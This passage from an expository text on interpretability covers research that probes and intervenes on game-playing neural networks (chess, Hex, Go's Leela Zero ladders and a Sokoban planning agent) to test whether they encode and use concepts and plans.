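*Excess Separability* (2026), summing up the debate about probes in language research, calls a linear probe's failure to find a concept only weak evidence that the concept is absent. In *Empirical Evaluation of Concept Probing for Game-Playing Agents* (2024), Pálsson and Björnsson built a case in which they knew what information the network held. They trained an autoencoder, a network that squeezes its input through a narrow layer and then reconstructs it. Theirs compressed the 768 numbers describing a chess position into 32 and restored them almost perfectly, so whatever the restored position contained must have passed through the narrow layer.

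They probed this layer during training for two simple facts, whether White has a queen and whether a white queen stands on its starting square. The linear probe's accuracy rose at first and then declined, as if the network were losing the information. Over the same period, both facts either became easier to read from the reconstruction or were already perfectly readable there. A probe with two hidden layers followed the true trend much better. The information was now in a form that a linear probe could not read, which could also explain some of the fading in the chess networks.

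In the same study, Pálsson and Björnsson tested whether a probe's accuracy indicates how much a concept matters. They retrained Stockfish's evaluation network six times, each time leaving out all positions that contained a particular concept. Stockfish's network, like the one Lomasov and colleagues probed, learned from evaluated positions and not by reinforcement. Each retrained version then played 9,000 games against one trained on all the positions, and the researchers measured the concept's importance by the loss in Elo points, the usual scale of chess strength.

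| Concept left out of training | Loss in Elo points |
|---|---|
| Only one side has a queen | 31.6 |
| Only one side has the bishop pair | 21.7 |
| Only one side has a pair of rooks | 11.7 |
| Only one side has a pair of knights | 10.0 |
| One bishop each, on opposite colours | 6.7 |
| Exactly five pawns on dark squares | 1.8 |

The last concept was deliberately irrelevant, and its loss was too small to distinguish from chance. The network trained without positions where only one side has the bishop pair also undervalued the second bishop, which suggests that omitting those positions removed roughly what it was meant to remove.

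Across the six concepts, probe accuracy on the normal network correlated with the Elo loss at 0.69 for linear probes and 0.73 for neural ones. The drop in accuracy from the normal network to the one trained without the concept correlated more strongly with the Elo loss, at 0.83 for linear probes and 0.92 for neural ones. Subtracting the accuracy on an untrained network instead brought no improvement. Pálsson and Björnsson therefore recommend more complex probes, which seems to contradict Hewitt and Liang's preference for simple ones. The two approaches can be combined, since a neural probe can find information that a linear one misses, and a control task can show how much of the neural probe's accuracy comes from memorising.

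Six concepts are very few for a correlation, and leaving out positions may have kept the networks from learning other things as well. But even without the correlation, the bishop pair and the knight pair show a mismatch between probe accuracy and playing strength. The probes detected both with almost identical accuracy, yet leaving out the bishop pair weakened the program about twice as much. Accuracy alone would therefore have given no reason to repair one concept before the other.

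## Concepts an agent encodes and concepts it uses

After a probe finds a concept in an agent's activations, an investigator still has to determine whether the agent's moves depend on it.

### Why a readable concept may have no effect

Networks encode a lot of information that doesn't affect the agent's actions. Some of it is input copied from layer to layer. A network may also compute a concept for its value output but not use it in its policy.

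The three-activation probe for "in check" shows how this can happen. The activations were (2, −1, 0.5), the probe's weights were (1, 0.5, −1) and its bias was −0.2, which gave a score of 0.8 and a probability of 0.69. Now add the weights to the activations:

(2, −1, 0.5) + (1, 0.5, −1) = (3, −0.5, −0.5)

The new score is

(3 × 1) + (−0.5 × 0.5) + (−0.5 × −1) − 0.2 = 3.05

and σ(3.05) is about 0.95. It looks as if the agent has become nearly certain that it is in check. But the rise follows from arithmetic alone. Adding the weights to any activations at all raises the score by w · w, here 1 + 0.25 + 1 = 2.25, and the same would happen with a probe fitted to coin tosses.

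Whether the agent's play changes depends on how the next layer uses these activations. Suppose it uses only the sum of the first and the third. That sum was 2 + 0.5 = 2.5 before the change and is 3 − 0.5 = 2.5 after it. Every later number in the network stays the same, including the move probabilities, even though the probe's reading has risen from 69% to 95%. The change lies in the layer's null space, the set of changes v for which Wv = 0, where W is the layer's weight matrix.

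In real networks, too, a probe can read information that the network does not use. *Amnesic Probing* (2020), a study of language models, found that high probe accuracy does not mean that a model uses the information for its main task. Nagar and Tan (2026), in *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?*, used reinforcement learning to train small language models to play tic-tac-toe. Their probes could perfectly separate legal boards from boards that no game can reach, yet the models chose moves on the impossible boards as they would on legal ones. This example is weaker than it looks, because training did not reward the models for treating impossible boards differently. Showing that an agent fails to use a concept requires knowing how the agent would behave if it did use it.

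### Hex positions that require the concept

Board games make this possible, because an experimenter can build a position in which one concept decides the result. Lovering and colleagues built such positions for Hex, in which two players take turns filling cells on a board of hexagons. Black tries to connect the top edge to the bottom, and White the left edge to the right. The game has no captures or draws.

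The basic pattern in Hex is the bridge. Two stones of one colour don't touch, but they share two empty neighbouring cells, A and B. If the opponent fills A, the player fills B, and vice versa, so the stones are as good as connected. The study covered nine concepts:

- the bridge and three larger patterns that work in a similar way, the crescent, the trapezoid and the span;
- edge patterns, which guarantee that a stone can reach the edge of the board;
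- two outcomes of a ladder, here a row of forced moves along an edge: an escape, where the attacker breaks through, and a bottleneck, where the defender holds;
- dead cells, which cannot affect the result whoever fills them, and captured cells, which one player effectively owns already. A good player leaves both alone.

The main agent was an AlphaZero-style program for a 9 × 9 board, with eight layers and a small search of 64 nodes per move. When it moved first, it won 92% of its games against MoHex, a strong conventional program. Lovering and colleagues examined it at 21 training checkpoints.

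For the probes, they generated 2,500 boards per concept by placing the pattern in different spots and adding random enemy stones. The boards without the concept had the same numbers of stones, but with the pattern's stones scattered. They measured selectivity against boards whose cells they shuffled by a fixed rule, which preserves the information on the board but destroys its meaning in Hex. The trained agent encoded most of the helpful patterns with high selectivity. The two ladder concepts scored low, perhaps because these patterns sit along the edges and have so few arrangements that a probe can detect them without relying on what the network has learned.

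The layer where probes read a concept best depended on the position. Lovering and colleagues call a concept short-term if using it now is enough to win, because the pattern already connects to the player's edges, and long-term if those connections are still missing. Probes read short-term concepts best in the final layers and long-term ones best in the middle layers. Smaller agents with two and four layers showed the same tendency. Short-term concepts may appear later because they require information from across the whole board, and so more layers of computation, or because they bear directly on the next move, which the network determines at the end. Someone who probes a single layer for bridges may therefore find them in one kind of position and miss them in another.

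The researchers tested the agent's play on 100 further boards per concept. They linked each helpful pattern to the agent's edges and extended the opponent's chain up to the pattern, so the agent wins if it answers correctly and loses otherwise. In the bridge test, the opponent plays A and the agent must play B.

The test boards include a threat from the opponent because the agent earns the same reward for a slow win as for a quick one. Without the threat, it may leave a bridge unfinished because it can still win later. In one winning position, it took more moves than necessary in 49 of 100 continuations. It passed fewer tests on boards without the threat, and an experimenter who used only those boards might have wrongly concluded that it didn't understand the patterns.

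By the end of training, the agent could use all seven helpful concepts to win. It still wasted moves on dead or captured cells in about a quarter of the tests for those two concepts, which were also harder to read with probes. Lovering and colleagues describe the agent as sometimes "blind or agnostic" to a winning move. A blind agent lacks the concept, but being agnostic hardly counts as a flaw, because the agent has already won and loses no reward by wasting a move.

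Passing a test is also ambiguous, because the agent could pass all the tests for helpful patterns by following one general rule, to block any chain that is about to win. The researchers acknowledge this but reply that the agent's scores differed somewhat between patterns. A more basic problem is that the losing replies lose quickly, so a search can discover this by trying them out, even if nothing in the network corresponds to a bridge.

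### Whether search finds concepts before the network does

Lovering and colleagues partly dealt with this problem by scoring the search and the network's own policy separately. Both began to pass the tests around halfway through training, but the search improved first. Its play also began to improve before probe accuracy did. They conclude that the search discovers the concepts and the network learns them later, as training pushes its policy towards the moves the search selects.

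One would expect this order from the way AlphaZero learns, but the evidence is not conclusive. A linear probe can miss an early encoding in a more complex form, which would make the encoding seem to come later than it did. On the other hand, the network receives the board as a flat list of cells and has to learn which of them are neighbours. It began to do so only about halfway through training, after play on the tests had started to improve, and it could hardly have recognised a bridge before it represented which cells touch.

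Li, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *When Search Teaches Style*, directly tested how much a network absorbs from rules imposed on its search during training. They trained AlphaZero-style agents on Go and on Gomoku, a game of getting five stones in a row. For some agents, they added a hand-written module that restricted the search to urgent moves, such as blocking a line of four, whenever there were any. They then removed the module and measured how often each agent found a necessary defence. In Gomoku, agents trained with the module found the defence 26.3% of the time, compared with 13.8% for agents trained without it. In Go, the rates were 33.8% and 0.6%.

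With the module switched back on, the rate was close to 100% in both games, as its design guarantees. So the networks had learned part of what the search supplied, but most of the good defence still came from the module. What they learned was also narrow. In one comparison, training with the module gave an advantage of 17.3 percentage points on familiar kinds of threat but only 1.3 points on kinds the agents had never met. An investigator should therefore test an agent's network with and without the search, because a concept that appears in the agent's play may be missing from the network.

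### The gap in the Hex study

Lovering and colleagues admit that they did not link misreading a concept on a board to failing to use it there. They used different boards for their probes and their tests of play, so only the overall percentages can be compared.

A probe might recognise the bridge on 90% of boards while the agent wins 90% of its tests. If both are tested on the same 100 boards, the ten that the probe misreads could be the same ten that the agent loses. If the two kinds of failure were unrelated, only about one board would show both, and better recognition of bridges would prevent very few losses. The experimenter has to run the probe on the same boards the agent plays to distinguish these cases.

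Even a perfect overlap would leave some doubt, since crowded boards might cause both the probe and the agent to make mistakes for separate reasons. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2024) reports that the attention maps of a later Hex network, which show how strongly the network connects different cells, highlight stones linked by bridges and similar patterns. This also does not show that the links affect the chosen move.

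### Removing, copying and adding a concept

To test whether an agent uses a concept it encodes, researchers change the network's activations while keeping the board the same. *Understanding Decision-Making Mechanisms in Neural Routing Solvers* (2026) describes a two-step method that studies of chess and Sokoban agents have established. A probe first shows that the information is present in the network, and an intervention then shows whether the network relies on it.

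**Removing it.** An ablation takes the concept out. In the worked example, this means subtracting the part of the activations that lies along the probe's weights:

z − [(w · z) / (w · w)] w = (1.56, −1.22, 0.94)

The weighted sum is now zero and only the bias remains, so the probe gives 45% for this position and any other ablated the same way. The imaginary next layer still receives 1.56 + 0.94 = 2.5, so the agent's move does not change. In this case, the ablation correctly shows that the agent was not using the direction.

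In a real network, removing one direction may not remove a concept, because a newly fitted probe may find it along another. Amnesic probing therefore removes one direction after another until linear probes can no longer predict the concept, and then measures the change in behaviour. *Understanding AI from the Inside* points out that this assumes the concept can be removed without damaging anything else. Deleting several directions may make the agent play worse whether or not it uses the concept. A useful control is to delete the same number of random directions and see whether play suffers as much.

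Ablation can also miss a concept that the network encodes twice, because the second copy makes up for the loss of the first. Partial duplication may explain a result in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025), which examines a network trained to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. The researchers intervened on the neurons tied to one diagonal pattern that makes a move legal. The probability of that move fell to a level between those of legal and illegal moves, presumably because other parts of the network still supported the move.

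Activation patching runs the network on one position while replacing some of its activations with those from another. The copied values come from the network itself, so the experimenter doesn't need to decide how large a change to make. Nagar and Tan prepared 100 pairs of tic-tac-toe boards that differed only in the position of one opposing piece but had different best moves. Without patching, their model played the other board's best move in 10 of the 100 cases. Copying in the other board's activations at layer 25 of 28 raised this to 66. Copying from an unrelated board transferred that board's move in only 12 cases, and copying between the paired boards at layers 13, 17 or 21 had no effect.

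The controls rule out general disruption as the explanation. But the model may already have computed its move by layer 25, so the copying could transfer that move rather than a concept about the board. A test of whether an agent uses a particular concept should use two positions that differ in that concept and as little else as possible, and should copy only the part of the activations thought to encode it.

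An experimenter can test whether an agent uses a concept by adding the concept's direction to the agent's activations and checking whether play changes as expected for that concept. *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023) reports that strengthening a concept's direction in AlphaZero's activations shifts its chess moves towards that concept. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) recounts a related experiment that edited an Othello network's internal representation of the board without changing the input. The network then predicted moves that were legal on the edited board. Both results meet the standard for saying that a network uses a concept.

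A failure to change the move is harder to interpret. Nagar and Tan's probes could tell perfectly whether X or O was to move, but adding the direction from one case to the other, at six layers and many strengths, never made the model switch sides. Random directions of the same size did disrupt its output at extreme strengths, so the changes were reaching the computation. The model must still use information about whose turn it is, because it writes X's moves as the numbers 1 to 9 and O's as 10 to 18. The prompt makes clear whose turn it is, and later layers can presumably recover it from there. The experiment shows that the move doesn't depend on that one direction alone, not that the model ignores whose turn it is.

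All three methods can also produce activations that the network would never produce by itself. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) give a simple geometrical example in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*. If a network's natural activations fill a disc of radius 1, the points (1, 0) and (0, 1) both lie on its rim. An experimenter who combines the first coordinate of (1, 0) with the second coordinate of (0, 1) gets (1, 1), which is outside the disc, about 1.41 from its centre.

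Such a shift is harmless if it lies in a direction that later layers ignore. It can be misleading if it activates parts of the network that are normally inactive, because the agent may then make the predicted move through computations it never uses in real games. Grant and colleagues found such shifts with three common methods, although they stress that a shift alone does not invalidate a result. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on the theory of deep learning, recommends combining several interventions. Copying the activations should restore a behaviour and ablating them should destroy it, both effects should hold on new examples, and copying unrelated activations should do neither.

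### How Leela Zero reads ladders

The ladder in Go is a good subject for such an experiment, because whether a move is good can depend on a single distant stone. A group of stones in Go stays on the board as long as it touches at least one empty point. In a ladder, the attacker leaves a group with only one such point. The defender extends the group into that point, so that it touches two empty points, and the attacker fills one of them. This repeats diagonally across the board until the group reaches the edge, where the defender runs out of space and loses the whole group. But if another of the defender's stones, called a ladder breaker, already stands in the path, the group connects to it and escapes.

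In 2023, researchers studied how Leela Zero, an open-source copy of DeepMind's program AlphaGo Zero, handles ladder breakers. They looked only at its neural network, without the search. The network's input contains the stones of the last eight positions and whose turn it is, but no information about ladders. The network has 40 layers with 256 channels each, and each channel is a 19 × 19 grid with one number for every point on the board.

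They built 50 pairs of boards with a ladder under way, one board in each pair with a breaker and one without. On the boards without a breaker, the policy gave the move that continues the ladder a typical probability of 39.7%. With a breaker, this fell to 3.4%. The network evidently takes the breaker into account, and the question was where. The researchers copied activations from the board with the breaker into the network's run on the board without it, and measured

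effect = (log p_copied − log p_clear) / (log p_breaker − log p_clear)

Here p is the probability that the agent continues the ladder. Its three values are for the clear board, the board with the breaker, and the clear board after copying. The effect is 0 if copying does not change p and 1 if copying lowers p as much as a real breaker does.

Copying between pairs of layers showed that the first five had an unusually large influence. Copying channel 118 alone in those five layers had an effect of 79.9%, which corresponds to a fall in the probability from 39.7% to about 5.6%. The next most important channel had an effect of 15.7%. Copying channel 118 replaced only 1,805 of the roughly 3.7 million numbers in the 40 layers.

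The channel also responds to the breaker about as early as it could. Each layer can pass information at most two points in any direction, so in one example position the breaker could affect the ladder move only after at least four layers. By the fifth layer, channel 118 differed sharply between the two boards.

The network therefore uses channel 118, but the channel does not encode "this ladder works". When the researchers moved one of the attacker's stones so that there was no longer a ladder, the policy changed completely but the channel barely changed. The channel seems to register something simpler, such as a defending stone along a certain diagonal, so other parts of the network must recognise the ladder. Channel 118 covers only one of the four diagonal directions, and later work found a similar early channel for each of the others.

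How the network computes the channel remains mostly unexplained. The researchers identified 154 combinations of layer and channel that contribute to it, but together these accounted for an effect of only 31.5%. They also copied the channel in only one direction, from boards with a breaker to boards without one. Many kinds of damage could make a good move less likely, although the weak effects of the other channels are evidence against that explanation here. The evidence would be even stronger if copying the channel the other way made the network continue a ladder that a breaker had ruined.

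The choice of boards matters most for diagnosing flaws. The researchers used ladders of only two starting lengths because Leela Zero was much less accurate on shorter and longer ones. They suggest that long ladders are rare in its training games, since players seldom play them out. A diagnosis would begin with the excluded boards. If channel 118 fails to register the breaker there, and copying in the correct value makes the policy abandon the ladder, then the network represents the breaker incorrectly. If the channel is already correct, the fault must lie in the later layers.

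## Plans inside an agent that plays Sokoban

Channel 118 in Leela Zero matters for a single decision, whether to continue a ladder now, whereas a strategy links decisions an agent will make at different times. To find a strategy inside a network, researchers have to show that many encoded concepts together form a course of action, and that the agent follows it. The most detailed evidence of this comes from an agent that plays Sokoban.

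### The game and the agent

Sokoban is a puzzle on a grid of walls and floor. In the version these studies use, the playable area measures 8 × 8 squares and contains four boxes and four targets. The agent walks up, down, left or right, and pushes a box by walking into it. It can push only one box at a time and cannot pull. A box in a corner stays there, so if the corner is not a target, the level may become unsolvable. The agent earns one point for each box it pushes onto a target and ten for finishing the level. It loses one point for pushing a box off a target and a small amount for every step.

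The agent is a Deep Repeated ConvLSTM (DRC), a design that DeepMind researchers introduced in 2019. It has no built-in simulator of the game and no tree search. Each of its network's three layers keeps a grid of activations that lines up with the board, in 32 channels. A layer updates a square's activations mainly from those of the same square and its neighbours, using the same weights for every square. Before each move, the network runs through its three layers three times, and each run is called a tick. The activations carry over from one move to the next, so the network can continue a computation it began several moves earlier.

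The DRC that Bush and colleagues trained solves 97.3% of unseen levels from the standard set. Such agents solve even more levels if experimenters make them stand still for the first few steps, which gives the network extra ticks on the same board. This improvement suggests planning, but a collection of rules of thumb that needs several ticks to settle might improve in the same way.

### Planning as a testable claim

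Bush and colleagues define a plan as a sequence of possible future actions. On their definition, an agent plans if it meets three conditions:

1. It forms plans.
2. It evaluates them by predicting their consequences.
3. These plans influence what it does.

Definitions of planning in reinforcement learning usually also require an explicit model of the environment. A DRC has no such model, so Bush and colleagues require only that the agent predict consequences in some way.

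An agent could fail any of the three conditions. It might react only to the current board and encode nothing about later moves. It might always follow the first route it forms, even into a dead end. Or it might encode an accurate forecast of its own behaviour that no later computation uses.

Researchers also have to guess the form in which the network stores a plan. The agent apparently doesn't encode an ordered list of its upcoming actions, which would be a natural guess, or at least not in a form that a linear probe can read. Bush and colleagues trained linear probes to predict the action one to ten steps ahead from all the activations in a layer. Although these probes had 10,240 parameters each, they did only a little better than probes trained on the bare board.

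### Reading routes from single squares

They also guessed that the agent encodes plans on the squares of the board, using the two five-class concepts introduced earlier, box push direction and agent approach direction. A probe for a square received only the 32 activations at that square in one layer, so it needed 160 parameters.

Because "never" is the right answer for most squares, Bush and colleagues replaced accuracy with a score called F1, computed separately for each class:

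F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Precision is the share of the probe's predictions of a class that are correct, and recall is the share of the class's actual cases that the probe correctly identifies. The macro F1 is the average of the five classes' F1 scores, so a rare class counts as much as a common one.

For box pushes, a baseline probe that saw only the contents of the square scored 0.96 on "never" but zero on "up", "down" and "left". Its macro F1 works out to about 0.25. The probe on the second layer's activations scored above 0.91 on every class, with a macro F1 of about 0.93. For the agent's own steps, macro F1 is about 0.23 for the baseline and 0.86 for the second-layer probe.

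This baseline is weak because a single square of the input does not show the surrounding walls, while the activations at that square have already combined information from its surroundings. The comparison is fairer when both probes use a patch of 3 × 3 squares. For box pushes, the baseline then rises to about 0.52, while the probe on the activations rises only slightly, to about 0.95. The gap is still wide. The probe on the activations gains little from the neighbouring squares, which suggests that the network stores each direction at the square it concerns.

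The predictions usually form connected routes from boxes to targets when drawn as arrows on the board. The routes contain mistakes, more often in the agent's own path than in the boxes' paths.

### Whether the agent evaluates its routes

The evidence for the second condition is mostly visual. Bush and colleagues designed levels to test it and decoded the agent's routes at each tick. In one level, the first route would have pushed a box into a corridor that the agent later needed to walk through, and a longer route replaced it within a few ticks. In others, two boxes had routes to the same target until one route changed to lead to a free target. When the researchers added a wall across a planned route, a new route formed around it. When they removed a wall to open a shortcut, the agent switched to it in three of the five examples shown and kept the longer route in the other two.

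A measurement over 1,000 episodes is more informative than chosen examples, which cannot show how often such corrections happen. Bush and colleagues made the agent stand still for five steps, which added 15 ticks, and found that the decoded routes predicted its later behaviour better as the ticks went by.

In other purpose-built levels, a hasty move makes the level unsolvable. A box stands next to a target at the mouth of a dead-end corridor, with another box and target at the far end. Pushing the first box onto the near target earns a point at once but blocks the corridor. To solve at least half of these levels, the agent needed no thinking steps when the corridor was 2 squares long, two when it was 10 squares long and three when it was 14. This would be expected if the agent plans a route backwards from the far end and makes its mistake before the route has reached the entrance.

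In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024), Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues at the research organisation FAR.AI studied a DRC that they had trained for longer. They noticed that near the start of a level, the agent often walks in a circle without touching a box. It loses reward with every step, so this looks like a flaw.

Most of the circling seems to give the network time to finish its routes. At the start of a circle, the decoded routes had an average F1 of 51%, compared with 68% at the same moment in other episodes, and their F1 rose faster than usual during the circle. Forcing the agent to stand still for the first six steps of an episode removed about three quarters of the early circles. When the same number of stationary steps replaced a circle, the agent then followed its original path for at least 30 steps in at least 60% of levels. Training the agent not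 to circle, in order to save steps, might therefore make it fail more levels.

### Steering the agent onto a longer route

To test the third condition, Bush and colleagues edited the routes by adding a probe's weights for a class, such as "left", to the activations at a square. They used two kinds of level. In the first, the agent can walk to the boxes by a short or a long route. In the second, three boxes stand next to targets and the fourth can be pushed to its target by a short or a long route. Without these edits, the agent chooses the short route. They added the weights for "never" to the squares of the short route and the weights for the appropriate direction to the first square of the long one. They counted a trial as a success only if the agent then solved the level by the long route. As a baseline, they repeated the edits with random vectors of similar size.

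| Route and source of the edit | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's path, trained probes | 94.6% | 90.1% | 98.8% |
| Agent's path, random vectors | 33.7% | 29.8% | 27.8% |
| Box's path, trained probes | 56.2% | 72.7% | 80.6% |
| Box's path, random vectors | 31.5% | 30.9% | 4.1% |

The trained probes did better than random vectors in every layer, though the random vectors succeeded surprisingly often. For the agent's path, the random vectors' success rate had a standard deviation of more than 30 percentage points across five sets. Some of these vectors probably disrupted the short route badly enough to leave only the long one. The box result in layer 1 is the least convincing because the trained probes beat the random vectors by only about 25 points.

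The decoded plans are good evidence that the edits did more than disrupt the short route. Four steps into an edited episode, the decoded plan continued the long route across squares that the experimenters had not edited, so the network had extended the plan from the edited squares.

The 200 levels of each kind were rotated and mirrored copies of only 25 designs. The two routes in a level were also similar apart from their length, so a small intervention could change which one the agent took.

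### Probes that predict moves but do not control them

The 2024 study by Taufeeque and colleagues used a stricter test. It took states from the hardest standard levels and changed the direction encoded at the current square of the agent or a box. Bush and colleagues had added the same vector whatever the activations already were. Taufeeque and colleagues instead added just enough to bring the probe's score up to a chosen level α:

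h′ = h + p × max(0, α − h · p) / (p · p)

Here h is the list of activations and p is the list of the probe's weights for the chosen direction. If the score h · p is already at least α, nothing changes. The intervention also sets the scores for the other directions to zero.

The agent often did not follow an edit that would have pushed a box into an obvious dead end. The researchers therefore reported both the average success of the edits and a best case, which counts a success if any of the three alternative directions worked without causing such a dead end.

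| What the probe predicts | F1 | Average success | Best case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direction of box pushes | 86.4% | 49.3% | 82.5% |
| Direction of the agent's steps | 72.3% | 7.1% | 20.7% |
| Next box | 74.2% | 5.5% | 15.1% |
| Next target | 54.3% | 4.6% | 13.2% |

The probe for the next box predicts slightly better than the probe for the agent's steps, but editing with it changes behaviour less often. The probe for box pushes does much better than either.

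The 7.1% for the agent's steps seems to conflict with the 90 to 99% that Bush and colleagues achieved, but they edited an entire path, while the FAR.AI team edited one square and left contradictory information on all the others. The agent's steps also depend largely on where the boxes have to go. If the network computes the agent's path from the paths of the boxes, it can restore the old path after an edit to the agent's next step.

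Bush and colleagues found a similar mismatch in a DRC with nine layers and one tick per move. Probes read box pushes somewhat more accurately from layer 8 than from layer 6, but edits were much more successful in layer 6. The researchers suggest that several layers hold the box plan but only one changes it.

### The channels that hold the plan

A later FAR.AI study, *Interpreting learned search* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025), goes beyond probes to examine the same network's channels and weights. The researchers inspected all 96 channels by hand and found 59 "path channels", most of which are active on squares where a box or the agent will later move in a particular direction. Of the other 37, some mark targets, some collect the next action, and 21 have no clear meaning.

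Some path channels represent moves within roughly the next ten steps, and others represent moves up to about 50 steps away. This separation lets the network plan for two boxes to cross the same square in different directions, which a single arrow on the square could not represent. If one box will cross to the right and a second will later cross downwards, the network keeps "down" in a long-term channel while "right" is active in a short-term one. After the first box has passed, the network transfers "down" to a short-term channel.

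To test whether the agent relies on these channels, the team erased the channels' memory by replacing their activations at every step with those the network would have computed from the previous board alone. The channels could still respond to the board but could no longer build up a plan over several moves. Doing this to the 59 path channels cut the share of medium-difficulty levels solved by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the 37 other channels. To check whether the difference was due only to group size, the team repeated the test on 37 randomly chosen path channels, and the drop was still 41.3%.

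Editing the channels directly also worked better than editing with the earlier probes. For box movements, it made the agent take an alternative action in 86.3% of cases, compared with 82.5% in the probe's best case. For the agent's movements, the figures were 53.2% and 20.7%. This is probably because a linear probe gives weight to any channel that improves its predictions, including channels that are only correlated with the plan, so adding the probe's weights spreads part of the change over channels that do not steer the agent.

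The gap between the box figures is too small, given their margins of error, to support that explanation on its own. The gap for the agent's movements is much larger, and 53.2% may understate the effect of those channels, because they matter only when the agent is not pushing a box and the measurement also included cases when it was.

### How a route grows, fails and wins

The weights between the channels show how the network builds a route. The first computations mark short segments next to boxes and targets. At each tick, one set of weights extends a segment by one square in the same direction, forwards from a box or backwards from a target. A weaker set lets the segment turn. Walls and targets add negative activation, which stops the extension. When a forward and a backward segment meet, they form a complete route.

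The same weights remove bad routes. If a segment runs into a wall, the negative activation there spreads back along the segment and weakens it square by square, until an alternative route from the last turn can grow. Taufeeque and colleagues tested this in 512 levels. They looked for moments when part of a route lost more than half its strength right after a neighbouring square turned negative, and made the negative value positive. This prevented the weakening in 85.1% of cases in the long-term channels, but only 48.9% in the short-term channels, where negative values also have other functions.

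One of those functions is competition. On each square, every short-term direction strengthens itself and suppresses the others. An invented example shows the effect. Suppose "down" starts at 0.6 and "right" at 0.5, and at each update a direction's new strength is 1.5 times its own minus half of the other's, within the limits of 0 and 1:

| Update | Down | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.60 | 0.50 |
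| 1 | 0.65 | 0.45 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.35 |
| 3 | 0.95 | 0.15 |
| 4 | 1.00 | 0.00 |

A small initial lead for one route normally becomes a clear decision. But in a level with two equally good routes, both stayed active when the weights between "down" and "right" were set to zero.

The 2024 study concluded, with low confidence, that the DRC does not search by generating several plans, predicting the value of each and choosing the best. Its probe for the value of a plan had failed. According to the 2025 study, however, the agent does evaluate its plans, because the strength of a route's activations serves as its value and determines which route the agent keeps.

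But this strength is not a measure of reward. In one experiment, the team started the network with two partial routes, a long one of 13 squares and a short one of 7. When both were two squares from completion, the network chose the long one, whose activation was stronger when it reached the target. When the long route had three squares to go and the short one had two, the network chose the short one. The network thus favours the route that connects first, whatever its length. In ordinary levels, routes start growing at about the same time and advance one square at a time, so the first to connect is usually also the shortest.

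In the terms used for the back-rank example, this concept is wrong but almost always harmless. The agent meets the second condition only in a limited sense, because it discards routes that run into walls but chooses among the rest without comparing their lengths.

### Helping the agent out of a fatal mistake

Bush and colleagues also tried to make the agent play better. They built 200 more corridor levels, again from 25 designs. The agent solved none of them unaided, but it solved the vast majority when given thinking steps. It can therefore work out what it needs to know, but the relevant part of the plan is missing when it makes its first moves.

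The experimenters supplied that part by hand with two kinds of edit. One marked the entrance square with the agent's step into the corridor, as if the route from the far end had already reached that square. The other marked the square of the box at the entrance with a push that would move the box out of the way. They repeated the edits at every tick until the box moved.

Such edits let the agent solve levels that it otherwise always failed, but their success depended on the layer. In layer 2, editing the agent's path was highly successful, while editing the box's path did no better than random vectors. In layer 3, editing the box's path was much more successful than editing the agent's. Bush and colleagues suspect that the network detects conflicts between the two kinds of plan in layer 2 or between layers 2 and 3, so that later edits to the agent's path come too late to change the box's.

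The diagnosis is convincing because supplying the missing piece changes the outcome, but this is of little use as a repair, since someone has to solve each level first to know what to supply. Thinking steps don't require a known solution, but they help less in ordinary play. In the 2024 FAR.AI study, six thinking steps raised the success rate on medium-difficulty levels by 4.7%, and performance dropped slightly beyond 16 steps.

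### Making routes reach further

A second failure looks similar but has a different cause. The layers of a DRC can process a board of any size, but the final part of the network, which chooses the action, only accepts the size used in training. Taufeeque and colleagues replaced this part with a small readout fitted to imitate it. The readout chose the same action as the original part 77.9% of the time on medium-difficulty levels. The modified agent solved some much larger levels. But on simple zig-zag corridors, it succeeded on grids up to 15 × 15 and failed on every larger one, no matter how many thinking steps it had.

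More time could not help because, as Taufeeque and colleagues found in the 2025 study, activation in the path channels weakened as a route grew. On a 40 × 40 level, routes could not extend beyond 10 to 15 squares. Training had only required short routes. When the team multiplied the weights that carry activations between layers and between ticks by 1.2, the agent solved zig-zag levels up to 25 × 25 and also the 40 × 40 level, which contains a tempting dead end.

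A simplified calculation shows why the factor has to be chosen carefully. Suppose a route keeps 80% of its activation with each new square. After 15 squares, about 4% remains (0.8¹⁵). Multiplying 0.8 by 1.2 gives 0.96, which leaves about 54% after 15 squares. Multiplying it by 1.4 gives 1.12, so activation grows with every square, even on wrong routes that should fade.

Something similar happened in the real network, and no single factor worked for every level size. With a factor of 1.4, the plan on the 40 × 40 level got stuck in a loop and could not backtrack, while activations elsewhere changed chaotically. With a factor of 1.2, routes still faded on much larger levels.

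The repair is also broader than the explanation calls for, because it scales all the weights that carry hidden activations forward, not only those that extend routes. Scaling only the weights of the path channels, a more precise test of the explanation, gave a worse result. The fading is clearly visible and strengthening the signal helps, but other channels must contribute to long routes in ways the explanation leaves out.

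### Whether Sokoban is too easy a case

One fair objection is that a DRC trained on Sokoban is unusually easy to interpret. Its activations line up with the board, so a probe can look for a box's route at the squares the box will cross. What happens on a square depends mostly on its neighbours, which suits a network that also computes locally. Boxes and targets also mark where routes start and end. An agent whose layers mix the whole input together would lack these advantages.

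The objection casts less doubt on the claim that such agents plan than on the hope of diagnosing other agents in the same way. The FAR.AI team found similar path channels and competition in four more DRCs trained from different random starting weights, so the finding does not depend on a single training run. Bush and colleagues also examined a ResNet, a more common type of network that has no memory between moves. Its encoding of box pushes improved up to about the tenth of its 24 layers, and its encoding of the agent's steps improved up to about the sixteenth, as if successive layers served the same purpose as ticks in a DRC. Steering also worked in the ResNet after the experimenters made the edits four times as strong. But the ResNet also keeps its activations on a grid and plays Sokoban, so these results do not show that the same methods would work on agents that differ in those respects.

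Even in this favourable case, Taufeeque and colleagues cannot explain how the agent decides when to leave one box and work on another. Moving the agent by one square or slightly changing an obstacle sometimes alters the chosen plan for no apparent reason. An investigator could not yet trace a bad choice of this kind to its cause.

The method worked less well on a different game than on a different network. Bush and colleagues trained a DRC on Mini PacMan, in which the agent eats food in a maze while ghosts chase it. They found little when they probed for the direction of the agent's next step onto each square. After some experimentation, they got better results with a concept that covers only the next 16 steps, but they could not tell whether the network encodes the directions or just the squares. The decoded paths often led to a particular pill or an edible ghost, however far away it was.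 The researchers concluded that their concepts were probably only correlates of those the agent uses to plan.

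## Finding concepts that nobody has named

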